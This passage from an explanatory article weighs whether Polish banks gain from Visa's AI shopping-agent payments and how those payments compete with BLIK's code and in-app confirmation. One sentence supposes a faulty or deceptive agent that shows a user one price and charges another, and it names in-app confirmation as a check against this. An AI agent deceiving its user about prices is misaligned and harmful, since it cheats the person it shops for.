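If a bank spent 2 million złoty on changes to its app, fraud checks and complaints service, and earned a fee of 0.20 złoty on each 100-złoty purchase, it would need 10 million additional purchases to recover the money. If 700,000 of the 3.5 million potential pioneers were its customers and all of them used an agent, each would have to make about 14 extra purchases. If only one in ten did, each would have to make more than 140. The 2 million złoty is an invented figure, and a real project could cost much less if Visa or a supplier did most of the work. But because the fee is small, a bank needs either a great many purchases or another reason to take part.

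A bank might also use a shopping agent to keep customers in its app, where it can offer them loans or insurance. Or it might fear that customers will choose a competitor's card if its own does not work with a popular agent. That fear is a stronger reason to make the card compatible, which the bank can test through Agentic Ready at a fairly low cost, than to build its own agent.

Costs could also rise after the launch, because staff would have to spend time on disputes over agents' purchases. Handling a few hundred difficult complaints could use up the fees from a very large number of book purchases.

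### BLIK

In its Polish plans, Visa has to compete with BLIK, which many Polish shoppers use instead of a card. In an ordinary BLIK purchase, the customer opens their bank's app, copies a six-digit code that is valid for two minutes into the shop's page, and confirms the payment in the app. Some shops can remember the customer, who then only has to confirm the payment.

BLIK handled about 2.4 billion payments in 2024, roughly half of them online. To use Visa's agent, many Polish shoppers would therefore have to let software fill the basket and also pay by card in shops where they normally use BLIK. The 5.7 million people in Visa's survey said they were interested in shopping agents, but the published results don't show that they would want those agents to use a card.

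Three of the five banks in Visa's test, PKO Bank Polski, mBank and Bank Millennium, are also among the owners of the company that runs BLIK, as is Mastercard. If agents became popular, these banks could benefit whether the agents paid through Visa or BLIK, so they have little reason to push their customers towards Visa.

Confirmation in the bank's app suits an agent much better than a six-digit code, which the customer would have to fetch and pass on within two minutes. An agent could fill the basket and send a payment request, and the customer would see the shop and the amount in an app that the agent's company does not control. This would make it harder for a faulty or deceptive agent to show one price and charge another. Confirming in the app would also give the customer much the same control as the fingerprint in Visa's test, through a procedure that millions of Poles already know.

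BLIK is already preparing for agents through its trial with PayU, but it has not published enough about the trial to compare its results with Visa's. Even a single successful transaction would be little evidence of demand, as is Visa's video.

Cards keep some advantages over BLIK. They work at foreign shops that don't accept BLIK, which would be useful when an agent is looking for a rare edition or a cheap hotel, and Visa's chargeback rules give the buyer a familiar way to dispute a purchase. These advantages are smaller when a Polish customer buys from a Polish shop. A shop such as Empik that builds its own agent could let customers choose between cards and BLIK, so the agent might become popular without bringing Visa many new payments.
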